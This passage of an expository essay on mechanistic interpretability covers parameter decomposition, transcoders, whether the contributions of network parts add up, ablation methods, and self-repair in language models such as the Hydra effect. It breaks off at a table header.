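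In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of a small language model with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions. During training, one group always received activations from the original model. The best of this group raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 0.18. But when each transcoder instead received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, the increase was about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained under this second condition also did badly when given the original model's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each layer does.

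This evidence comes from the developers of a rival method. Researchers usually train transcoders to match each layer's output, which leaves less room for such compensation. In the same experiments, transcoders trained on one layer at a time were more robust, although inserting all four together still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99.

### Subspaces

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are designed to find single directions, but a feature such as the weekdays arranged in a circle needs a plane. Engels and colleagues (2024) found a group of latents in GPT-2 that together form such a circle, and Sharkey and colleagues list this kind of geometry among what the dictionaries learned by these methods leave unexplained.

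Treating the plane that contains the circle as the part also removes one source of disagreement between runs. Two perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂ define a plane, but (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2 define the same plane. If one run found the first pair and another found the second, the runs would seem to disagree, because each direction's best match has a cosine similarity of only 0.71. But deleting the plane has the same effect whichever pair describes it. According to Hu and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) similarly found that individual features varied between independently trained sparse autoencoders, while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

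The drawback is that researchers can make any subspace more stable by enlarging it. The whole residual stream of GPT-2 small is a 768-dimensional subspace that every run would find, but calling it a part explains nothing. Researchers therefore need a rule for when to stop merging directions. For instance, they could count a subspace as one part only if they cannot divide it into smaller subspaces that they can change separately with predictable results.

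### From activations to weights

Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms among the weights because weights help to carry out a network's computations, whereas activations are the results. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may lie in many neurons and several layers, but one can write them as a single vector with an entry for every weight in the network. Subtracting this vector should delete the fact without changing the network's outputs on inputs that don't require it. The earlier example of a network with two weights illustrates the same idea.

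Attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025) searches for components, which are vectors that sum to the network's weights. It aims for simple components, each involving few layers and few directions in each layer, and for as few of them as possible to be used on any input. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and adjusts them to match the original network's output.

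The method found the expected components in three toy networks. One of these was the network with 50 neurons and 100 features discussed earlier, but Bhagat and colleagues later found a flaw in its task, so it is unclear what the method should have found there. The method was also impractical for language models. Every component is as large as the network, so 10,000 components for GPT-2 small would contain more than a trillion numbers. Researchers also have to choose k in advance, and gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

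Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each of these pieces, called subcomponents, reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Applied to an activation x, the first subcomponent gives (v₁ · x)u₁. For a 768-by-768 matrix, each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to store instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows, which allows for superposition, and researchers can later group subcomponents into larger components.

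A second network replaces the gradients and the choice of k. For each piece and each input, it predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalizes any change in the output. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while shrinking or deleting a piece with g = 0 should leave the output unchanged. Another penalty pushes every g down, so g should stay high only on inputs where the piece affects the output. The stochastic method recovered the expected components in the same three toy networks and in two harder ones.

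### Why the ablations are adversarial

Bushnaq and colleagues published the next version, adversarial parameter decomposition, in April 2026. It has four requirements:

- Parameter-faithful: the components sum to the network's weights. A leftover component for each matrix makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.
- Minimal: as few components as possible are causally important on any one input.
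- Mechanistically faithful: the important components are enough to produce the output, whichever of the other components are also present.
- Simple: each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Without the requirement of mechanistic faithfulness, someone could invent a component for each training text that produces the right output for that text, label it important only there, and add one more component so that they all sum to the network's parameters. This decomposition needs only one component per text, but it is a lookup table that could be built without examining how the network works. Mechanistic faithfulness excludes it because adding the components for other texts would ruin the output.

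Random ablations are a weak test of this requirement. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant components each change a token's score by 0.1, half raising it and half lowering it, so their effects cancel. Multiplying each component by a random number between 0 and 1 typically changes the score by about 0.9, but deleting only the components that lower the score raises it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also search for the combination of partial ablations that does the most damage, and train the decomposition to withstand it.

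The example also shows why complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, unused components can each contribute a little interference, and a thorough search will find a combination of ablations that makes the interference add up. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations someone might realistically want to perform.

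The rank-one form doesn't guarantee simplicity either. Two pieces that write to the same direction, uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, add up to u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is also rank-one, so a single piece can combine two unrelated jobs. To discourage this, the method penalizes pieces that are important on many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a general measure of how simple a computation is.

### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

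Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back, so the decomposition covers about 28 million parameters. It allowed up to 38,912 pieces and used 9,972. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were important at each token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place, without the leftover components. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

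| Pieces in place | Loss | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important pieces scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The result looks worse in percentages than in losses because a model's loss falls fastest early in training. When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. About 2% of the pieces therefore give a fairly good but incomplete reconstruction.

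The pieces withstood deliberately damaging ablations when the search for them was short, but not when it was long. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the divergence between the new and original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps it was 40, and the predictions no longer resembled the original ones. The search may have exploited harmless interference, as any thorough search would, or some of the "unimportant" pieces may matter.

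In the MLP layers, the decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This was partly because the decomposition was trained on the model's final predictions and the transcoders on each layer's output. When all the methods were trained on final predictions, the best transcoders raised the loss less than the decomposition did (0.23 compared with 0.42) under the conditions the transcoders were trained for. But the decomposition's increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 whether Bushnaq and colleagues replaced one layer or all of them, and whether or not errors carried over between layers.

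The weight pieces also seem to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while transcoders used nearly all their available latents. They also found that 57% of transcoder latents in a small version had several close matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of weight pieces. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because weight pieces from different runs often have no close match.

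Parameter components are about as easy to interpret as the latents of transcoders trained on each layer's output, at least by one measure. A language model had to spot which of five texts did not activate a given component or latent, and it did about equally well with both once importance values below 0.1 were ignored.

In the attention layers, the pieces have weights in several heads. This alone does not show that the heads share a computation, so Bushnaq and colleagues examined one behaviour more closely. Many language models, including this one, have a "previous token head", which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, each spanning several heads. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed attention to recent tokens in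 all the heads where it had been strong or moderate. Someone who treated heads as the parts might have attributed the behaviour to one head and overlooked the others. Both pieces are important on more than 96% of tokens, so they are also exceptions to sparse use.

The researchers also edited by hand a piece that was important at the start of emoticons, for example after a colon. Because a piece reads one direction and writes another, they could keep the first and change the second to raise the score of the letter "o". The model then became more likely to write ":o". They compared this edit with a small adjustment to the same weight matrix, trained with a standard method called LoRA. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed general text no less. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they cherry-picked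 the emoticons because the model had only a few pieces devoted to them. The edit therefore supports their account of this piece but is little evidence of how many others would be as easy to change.

We can also know the pieces without knowing the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues can graph how strongly one piece influences another on a given text, but nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph, because it leaves out how the pieces combine at the nonlinear functions.

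### Do separate runs find the same parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran each method with different random starting points. For every part in one run they found the closest match in another, and then averaged the cosine similarities:

| Parts | Average best match |
| --- | --- |
| Transcoder latents, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
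| Transcoder latents, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Directions that weight pieces read | 0.52 |
| Directions that weight pieces write | 0.48 |
| Whole weight pieces | 0.28 |

Before training, the similarity scores for weight pieces are about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole pieces. Whole pieces score lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities between their corresponding directions. If both similarities are 0.5, for example, the product is only 0.25.

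Even so, the weight pieces are much less stable than ordinary transcoder latents. Grouping them into larger components raised the figure only to 0.32, so the runs don't seem to differ only in how they divide the same components. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between runs. Still, if two runs give different lists of mechanisms, it is hard to see why either list should be *the* mechanisms of the network. Agreement would not prove a list correct either, since two sparse autoencoders could both find a latent for blue squares because both have the same penalty.

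### Are there real parts if several divisions work?

One might conclude from this that networks have no real parts. Whether that follows depends on how the divisions differ.

Two pairs of directions that define the same plane differ only in notation. A latent for base64 and a latent for digits in base64 differ in how specific they are, and both can be right. The two dictionaries for colours and shapes, however, suggest different predictions. The dictionary with separate latents suggests that training the network to respond differently to blue squares would also change its response to blue circles, while the dictionary with compound latents gives no reason to expect this. An experiment could settle which is right, but activations alone may not, which is one reason Hu and colleagues call the features that sparse autoencoders find underdetermined as mechanisms.

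Parts can also be relative to a purpose without being arbitrary. One can divide a country into postal districts to deliver letters, or into river basins to trace a chemical spill. But whether the spill stays within one basin depends on the terrain, not on anyone's purposes. Similarly, Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary to suit the task, but it takes experiments to find out which dictionary works well for that task.

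We could conclude that a network has no real parts if very different divisions of it all passed the same demanding tests on new inputs and had no structure in common. Nobody has shown this. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, the way the operations fit together is more stable than the components, which researchers would have to identify separately in each model.

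### What would favour one candidate

A fair comparison would test neurons, directions, subspaces and parameter components on the same model. Each method would get the same number of bits to describe its parts, so that none could score better just by using more or larger parts. Researchers would fix the divisions first, then predict the effects on new texts of interventions chosen by someone else, including removing several parts at once. Bushnaq and colleagues have made a start, but they developed one of the methods they compared and used only one small model.

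The case for directions would be much stronger if dictionaries above a certain size stopped gaining new latents and compounds, and if separate training runs found the same directions. If runs kept finding different directions that spanned the same subspaces, subspaces would be the better choice, especially if changes within a subspace had predictable effects. For example, moving an activation two days around the circle of weekdays should shift the model's answers by two days.

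Parameter components have best maintained their performance when test conditions change. They would be a convincing choice if this continued in much larger models and if components from different runs at least led to the same predictions about interventions. Neurons and heads would become attractive again if descriptions using them turned out to be nearly as short as the alternatives, since researchers can use them without training anything or accepting a reconstruction error. The best candidate may also vary within one network, because the network might store a fact about the sky differently from the circle of weekdays.

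## Do the contributions of the parts add up?

Whichever units researchers choose as the parts of a network, they also have to work out how the parts combine. A sum would be simplest, because researchers could then measure each part on its own and add up the results. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt calls a property of a whole aggregative if it does not depend on how the parts are organized. He proposed four conditions for this in 1986 and restated them in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006):

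- Rearrangement: the property stays the same if one rearranges the parts or exchanges them for equivalent ones.
- Size: adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
- Taking apart and reassembling: the property stays the same if one splits the system into groups of parts and puts it back together.
- Linearity: the parts do not help or hinder each other in producing the property.

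Very few properties meet all four conditions. Mass does, but volume does not, because salt dissolved in water takes up less space than the salt and water did separately.

A combination can be aggregative without being a sum. Two amplifiers in series that double and triple a signal multiply it by six in either order, and Wimsatt counts this as aggregative. But the order can matter once an amplifier reaches its output limit. If the doubling amplifier cannot output more than 10, a signal of 2 comes out as 12 when that amplifier is first and as 10 when it is second.

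### Emergence

Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, defines emergence as a failure of aggregativity, meaning that a property is emergent if it depends on how the parts are organized. One of his examples is an electronic oscillator, a closed circuit of a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source. None of these components oscillates on its own, but engineers can calculate the circuit's frequency from them. If the resistance is small, the frequency is about 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitance. The oscillation is emergent, but the parts and their arrangement explain it completely.

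Povich and Craver call this organizational emergence, and give the example of two stacked toothpicks that can catapult a raisin. They distinguish it from epistemic emergence, where people cannot predict the whole from the parts, and ontic emergence, where the parts and their organization do not sufficiently explain the whole. On their account, every mechanism is organizationally emergent, so a network can be more than the sum of its parts and still be explained mechanistically. Ontic emergence is implausible for a network, since anyone with the weights and the input can compute the output. Holists have a stronger case if they claim epistemic emergence that no feasible amount of research would remove.

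AI researchers also call an ability "emergent" if large models have it and smaller ones do not. This usage compares different models, whereas Wimsatt's definition concerns how one system relates to its parts.

### The four conditions in a transformer

In the indirect-object task discussed earlier, we can treat the attention heads and MLP layers as the parts and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the property.

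The heads within a layer meet the first and third conditions. They all read the same residual stream and the layer adds up their outputs, so their order and grouping make no difference. Both conditions fail across layers. Swapping a head in the second layer with one in the tenth would change the input each receives. Running the two halves of the network separately and adding the results would not work either, because the second half takes the first half's output as its input.

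Whether the size condition holds depends on how one describes the property. Removing a head changes only the amount of the model's numerical preference for one name over the other. But removing enough parts can stop the model from favouring the right name at all, so a property described as the ability to pick that name can disappear.

Linearity fails in three places:

- Normalization: before each layer and before the final scores, the model subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation (this is the rescaling that the formula for the residual stream left out). Every part affects the standard deviation, so it also affects how strongly later parts receive everything else.
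- Attention: a head's weights sum to one, so any part that increases the weight on "Mary" takes weight away from the other words.
- Activation functions: a neuron's output is not proportional to its input, so the effect of one contribution depends on what else the neuron receives.

Once the model has processed a text, however, its final vector is a sum of known terms, and this sum meets all four conditions as long as the terms stay fixed. Wimsatt warns that in cases like this, researchers often find that a system is approximately aggregative under special conditions and later forget those conditions.

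### Reading direct effects off the sum

Researchers use this sum to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. The scores for tokens are called logits, and the method is direct logit attribution. The contribution of part i to the preference for "Mary" is

u · cᵢ / σ

where cᵢ is what the part added to the residual stream, σ is the standard deviation of the final vector, and u is the direction that the last matrix uses to compare the two names. (One can absorb the other steps of the normalization into u and a constant.) *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) explains why this works: the difference between two scores is exactly linear in the normalized final vector. Together with the starting vector's share, the contributions therefore add up to the model's preference.

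These contributions do not show what the score would be without a part, because removing the part also changes σ, the number that normalization divides by. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), normalization divides it by its length, 5, and the score is the first coordinate, 3/5 = 0.6. A part that wrote (1.5, 2) contributes 1.5/5 = 0.3, half the score. Without that part, the vector would be (1.5, 2) with length 2.5, and the score would still be 0.6. *READ* (2026) describes the same problem in a video model, where normalization canceled 32 to 44% of the readout direction.

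Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in the contributions attributed to the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They subtracted each head's output from the final vector, recomputed the normalization, and compared the resulting change in the correct token's score with the head's attributed contribution. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a confidence interval of 30 to 66%.

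They then replaced the standard deviations with constants, one normalization at a time, and trained the model briefly after each replacement. The error fell to zero. The replacements raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.1 on their filtered test texts in the four sizes of GPT-2, so the models can do nearly as well without this source of interaction. On a very few unfiltered texts, however, the largest model's predictions became extremely bad. The replacements did not make attribution patching, the gradient method that Han and colleagues used, significantly more accurate, which suggests that normalization was not the main source of that method's errors.

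A part's direct effect, even when computed exactly, excludes its effects through later parts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that later heads can amplify a contribution, cancel it or reverse its sign, and that some contributions become relevant only after an MLP layer transforms them. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads mainly influence the Name Movers, so direct attribution would credit most of their effect to the Name Movers.

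The method is more reliable for parts close to the output. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied neurons in the second-to-last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Direct attribution agreed, except in magnitude, with the results of changing what the neurons sent straight to the output. Changing ten neurons together also had the same effect as the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. But these interventions affected only the direct path, which rules out most interactions in advance.

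Linear estimates can also work for indirect effects. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scored how strongly each component influences later layers, then cut that influence and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Among components in the same layer, the scores correlated with this drop in performance at 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is good evidence that linear scores can identify which components matter, but it does not show the effect of removing several at once.

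### Two parts and one unit

Two small cases show how much removing one part at a time can mislead. In both, two parts each add 1 to the input of the same unit. In the first case, the unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5. In the second, it outputs its input up to a maximum of 1.

| | Threshold at 1.5 | Cap at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with both parts | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with one part | 0 | 1 |
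| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of removing either part alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cost of removing both | 0.5 | 1 |
| Joint cost minus sum of single costs | −0.5 | 1 |

With the threshold, the losses from removing each part alone add up to 1, twice the most that can be lost. With the cap, someone who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither part matters.

The last row is the interaction between the parts. A negative interaction suggests that the output needs both parts, and a positive one suggests that either can replace the other. In both cases, each part writes 1 whatever the other does, so the interaction comes entirely from the unit that reads them.

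Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure the effects. Suppose a model is choosing between two names, and two heads each add 2 to the correct name's lead in score. With both heads, the lead is 4 and the probability of the correct name is 98%. The probability falls to 88% without one head and to 50% without both. The effects on the lead add up exactly, but removing one head lowers the probability by 10 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 48.

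With more than two parts, there can be interactions that no pair reveals. If d is the cost of removing the parts in its subscript, the three-way interaction is

I₁₂₃ = d₁₂₃ − d₁₂ − d₁₃ − d₂₃ + d₁ + d₂ + d₃

Ten parts have ten single effects, 45 pairwise interactions and 1,023 terms in all, the same number that Lewontin's ten linked genes require.

### Measured interactions

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a case in GPT-2 small that resembles the capped unit. Removing the three main Name Movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* similarly reports that removing a whole community of heads harmed a model's ability to continue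 repeated sequences far more than the summed effects of removing its parts separately.

Other studies found that removing parts together had less effect than the sum of their individual effects. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), removing attention heads and selected MLP neurons together from one medical language model had 24% less effect than expected, though this is a single, unreplicated measurement. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), removing six heads involved in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) together changed the output by only 17 to 24% of the sum of their individual effects.

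*Gotta Catch them all* attributes this shortfall to the heads compensating for each other, but they cannot do so once they have all been removed. The threshold case suggests a different explanation. If six parts are all essential to one result, removing any one of them eliminates the result. Removing all six therefore has the same effect as removing one, which is a sixth of the sum, or 17%. The heads might also push the output in opposite directions, so that the effects of removing them partly cancel.

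*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about a biology model. Joint effects averaged 74% of the sum of the individual effects for pairs of features and 59% for triples, and exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 three-way cases. The paper infers that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once. This does not follow, because a unit with a threshold is such a gate and produces joint effects below the sum.

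*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured all 45 pairs among ten heads in the indirect-object circuit. The two heads that could best substitute for each other were a Duplicate Token Head and an Induction Head, which, in Wang and colleagues' account, do the same job by different routes. The strongest cooperation was between an Induction Head and an S-Inhibition Head, which work in sequence. An explanation that divides the circuit into parts therefore fits the pattern of interactions, even though the heads' effects do not add up.

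None of this shows how common strong interactions are, because researchers mostly chose parts that they already thought were important or related. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) chose parts somewhat more arbitrarily, pairing the first head with the first MLP layer in each circuit that contained both. It found non-negligible interactions in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but tested only three pairs.

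### How much interaction each position allows

The view that networks have separable parts does not require the parts' effects to add up. Wimsatt borrows a distinction from the biologist Richard Levins between aggregate, composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, the arrangement matters, but studying each part in isolation is enough to specify it fully. In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may be unclear what they are. A network needs only to be a composed system to have separable parts. The threshold and the cap are both compatible with this, however large the interaction, because a short rule for the receiving unit explains the interaction. The view is harder to defend if one part changes what another part does, and not just how much the other part's output matters.

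The middle position allows this too, as long as researchers can state the dependence briefly. One way to check is to test whether pairwise interactions are enough to predict larger changes. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) did so with ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences. When the rows were partly suppressed, adding up their single effects predicted new cases no better than guessing the average. A fitted additive model explained 52% of the variance, and a model with pairwise interactions explained 89%. The interaction between one pair of rows was 2.01 when both were removed but only 0.05 when both were partly suppressed, so complete removals may exaggerate how much parts interact in normal use.

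Holism requires interactions that involve many parts at once and follow no short rule. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so researchers could measure every pair and use the results to predict the effect of removing larger groups chosen at random. If the predictions were still poor after the researchers included triples and allowed for thresholds, caps and normalization, that would be evidence for holism about heads. They would then have to repeat the test with other candidate parts, such as the weight components of Bushnaq and colleagues.

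## Removing parts to find their function: redundancy and self-repair

Much of the evidence so far comes from removing a part and seeing what goes wrong. The reasoning behind such experiments is usually this:

1. Without a certain part, a system does worse at one task and about as well as before at others.
2. The remaining parts work as they did before the removal.
3. So in the intact system, the part does something that the impaired task needs and the other tasks do not.

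Neuropsychologists have reasoned like this about brain damage since Broca. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls the premise that the remaining parts work as before the "locality" assumption, and argues that it is probably false in general. She re-examined selective impairments in knowledge of living things, disengaging visual attention, and consciously recognizing faces. In each case, she thought dropping the assumption led to a more plausible account of the normal mind. Researchers can still learn from damage without assuming locality, but they need a model of how the whole system responds.

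### Double dissociations without modules

A patient who can read concrete words but not abstract ones may simply find abstract words harder. A second patient with the opposite problem makes this explanation unlikely, so many neuropsychologists treat such a pair of opposite deficits, called a double dissociation, as evidence for separate modules.

In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation by damaging a single network that had learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. McClelland and Lupyan explain the result in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they made better use of the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its feedforward connections. Damage to the feedforward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract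 words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words, though neither set of connections was a module for one kind of word.

McClelland and Lupyan got a similar result from a simpler network that learned the past tense of English verbs. They introduced each problem before training, to imitate disorders of development:

| | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
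| Intact network | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending missing from 60% of examples | 38% | 97% |

The last row involves damage only to what the network could learn from, not to any part of the network. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes another way to be misled. When a single-mechanism network is damaged many times, its performance varies, and the extreme cases can look like a double dissociation. Averaging over many lesions, instead of picking out striking cases, guards against this.

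Bechtel accepts that a double dissociation alone does not establish totally separate pathways, but he replies that networks can imitate a double dissociation because their parts do different things. This seems right about Plaut's network, whose two sets of connections did contribute differently, though it would be a mistake to label them with the experimenter's categories, "abstract" and "concrete". Bechtel's reply does not cover the missing verb endings or the extreme cases, where the parts may not differ.

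Jonas and Kording (2017) showed how misleading such labels can be in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran three video games, and removed its transistors one at a time. Most removals either made no difference or stopped all three games, but some stopped only one, such as Donkey Kong. A transistor of this last kind helps with some basic operation, such as adding two numbers, that only the one game depended on, so it would be a mistake to call it a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors whose removal stopped every game are no easier to interpret, because a part can be essential just by supplying a condition that all the other parts need.

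### What replaces the missing part

When researchers remove a part of a network, they have to put some number in place of its activation. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation uses zero.
- Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of texts.
- Resample ablation uses its activation on another text.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show why these can give different answers. They study pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let a be a neuron's activation on one text, a′ its activation on the partner text, m the midpoint between them, and v the value that replaces a. They define the dose as

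λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one:

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −4 | 4 |
| Mean (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from another true statement (5) | 1 | −1 |
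| Value from another false statement (3) | −1 | 1 |

Here zero ablation sets the neuron well outside its normal range and pushes both statements far towards "false" instead of removing the neuron's signal. Mean ablation works for this pair, but not for every pair. If the activations were 4.6 and 4.4, replacing them with 4 would give the true statement a signal of −5. Resampling may leave the signal unchanged or reverse it, depending on which text supplies the value, so researchers have to average over many replacements.

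None of these choices is right for every purpose. Mean and resample ablation can preserve information that all the texts share, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments on the indirect-object circuit. This helps isolate the parts that handle differences between the texts but hides the parts that handle what they share.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Even with a well-chosen replacement, the locality assumption often fails in language models. Wang and colleagues discovered this in the indirect-object circuit, where Backup Name Mover Heads take over when the Name Movers are removed. Gong and colleagues measured this response in GPT-2 small. After they removed the three main Name Movers, the eight backup heads' direct contribution to the correct name's lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups'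 response helps preserve the behaviour.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer before and after the replacement.

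"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when an attention layer that contributed a lot to the preferred answer's score was removed, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Many late MLP layers normally lower the preferred answer's score, and they lowered it less after the removal. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

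The response also involved few layers. Apart from the one that compensated, later attention layers made almost the same direct contributions as before, and McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as relatively loosely coupled. This is some evidence for near-decomposability, but it concerns only direct effects on one token's score, so the layers might have affected each other in ways this measure misses.

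Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested several families of models on ordinary training text, and removed single attention heads. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

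Rushing and Nanda examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for a single head. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

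### Three mechanisms

Some of the recovery comes from normalization. Heads often write in a direction that the final vector already points in, so removing one makes the vector shorter, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies everything else. Let s be the token's original score, Δd the change in the head's direct effect, and r the original divisor divided by the new one. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the score changes by

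(r − 1)s + rΔd

If a head that contributed 0.5 to a score of 15 is removed, and the normalization divisor shrinks by about 2%, the remaining contributions are scaled up by r = 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalization has made up for more than half of the loss, although no other part has changed its behavior.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization can make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. The amount depends on the type of ablation. For one head they examined, the normalization divisor shrank on every token with zero ablation and on 91% of tokens with resampling.

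Another mechanism is the release of suppression. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, and the neuron appears to compensate for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda found many neurons like this. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of cases, though the layer has 11,008 neurons. They also checked a smaller model and found that the neurons responsible differed from text to text.

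In the third mechanism, other parts actually do more of the same job. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated all three mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to choosing the right name in the indirect-object task. The rest of the network restored 0.97 points of the name's lead. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that suppressed the name less, 0.51 from the net response of all other heads and MLP layers, and the small remainder from normalization.

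Ahmad and colleagues disagree that self-repair needs several explanations. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the dose to these neurons and measured the contribution E of other neurons and directions further on. Within the normal range of activations, they found that

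E = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for each direction (c may also differ between true and false statements). Of 81 directions, 68 had a reliable slope γ, and for 52 of them the slope was negative, so they helped the right answer more as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses to two intermediate ones fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these directions do not switch on in response to damage. They follow the same rule in the intact model, and ablation only reveals it.

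This is good evidence against a dormant backup that activates only after a failure, but weaker evidence that all self-repair is the release of opposition, because a helpful part that becomes more helpful also has a negative slope. The backup heads in GPT-2 small appear to be an example, since their combined direct contribution was already positive before Gong and colleagues removed anything. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the directions because they were linked to words about truth and falsehood, and tested only one task in the four larger models.

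### Does self-repair change with size?

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, on the indirect-object task. In each model, they removed heads that together contributed about 0.8 points to the correct name's lead over the wrong one. They then repeated the removal while keeping the outputs of the most responsive backup heads and two suppression heads unchanged.

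| Parameters | Contribution removed | Lead lost | Lead lost with responding heads held fixed |
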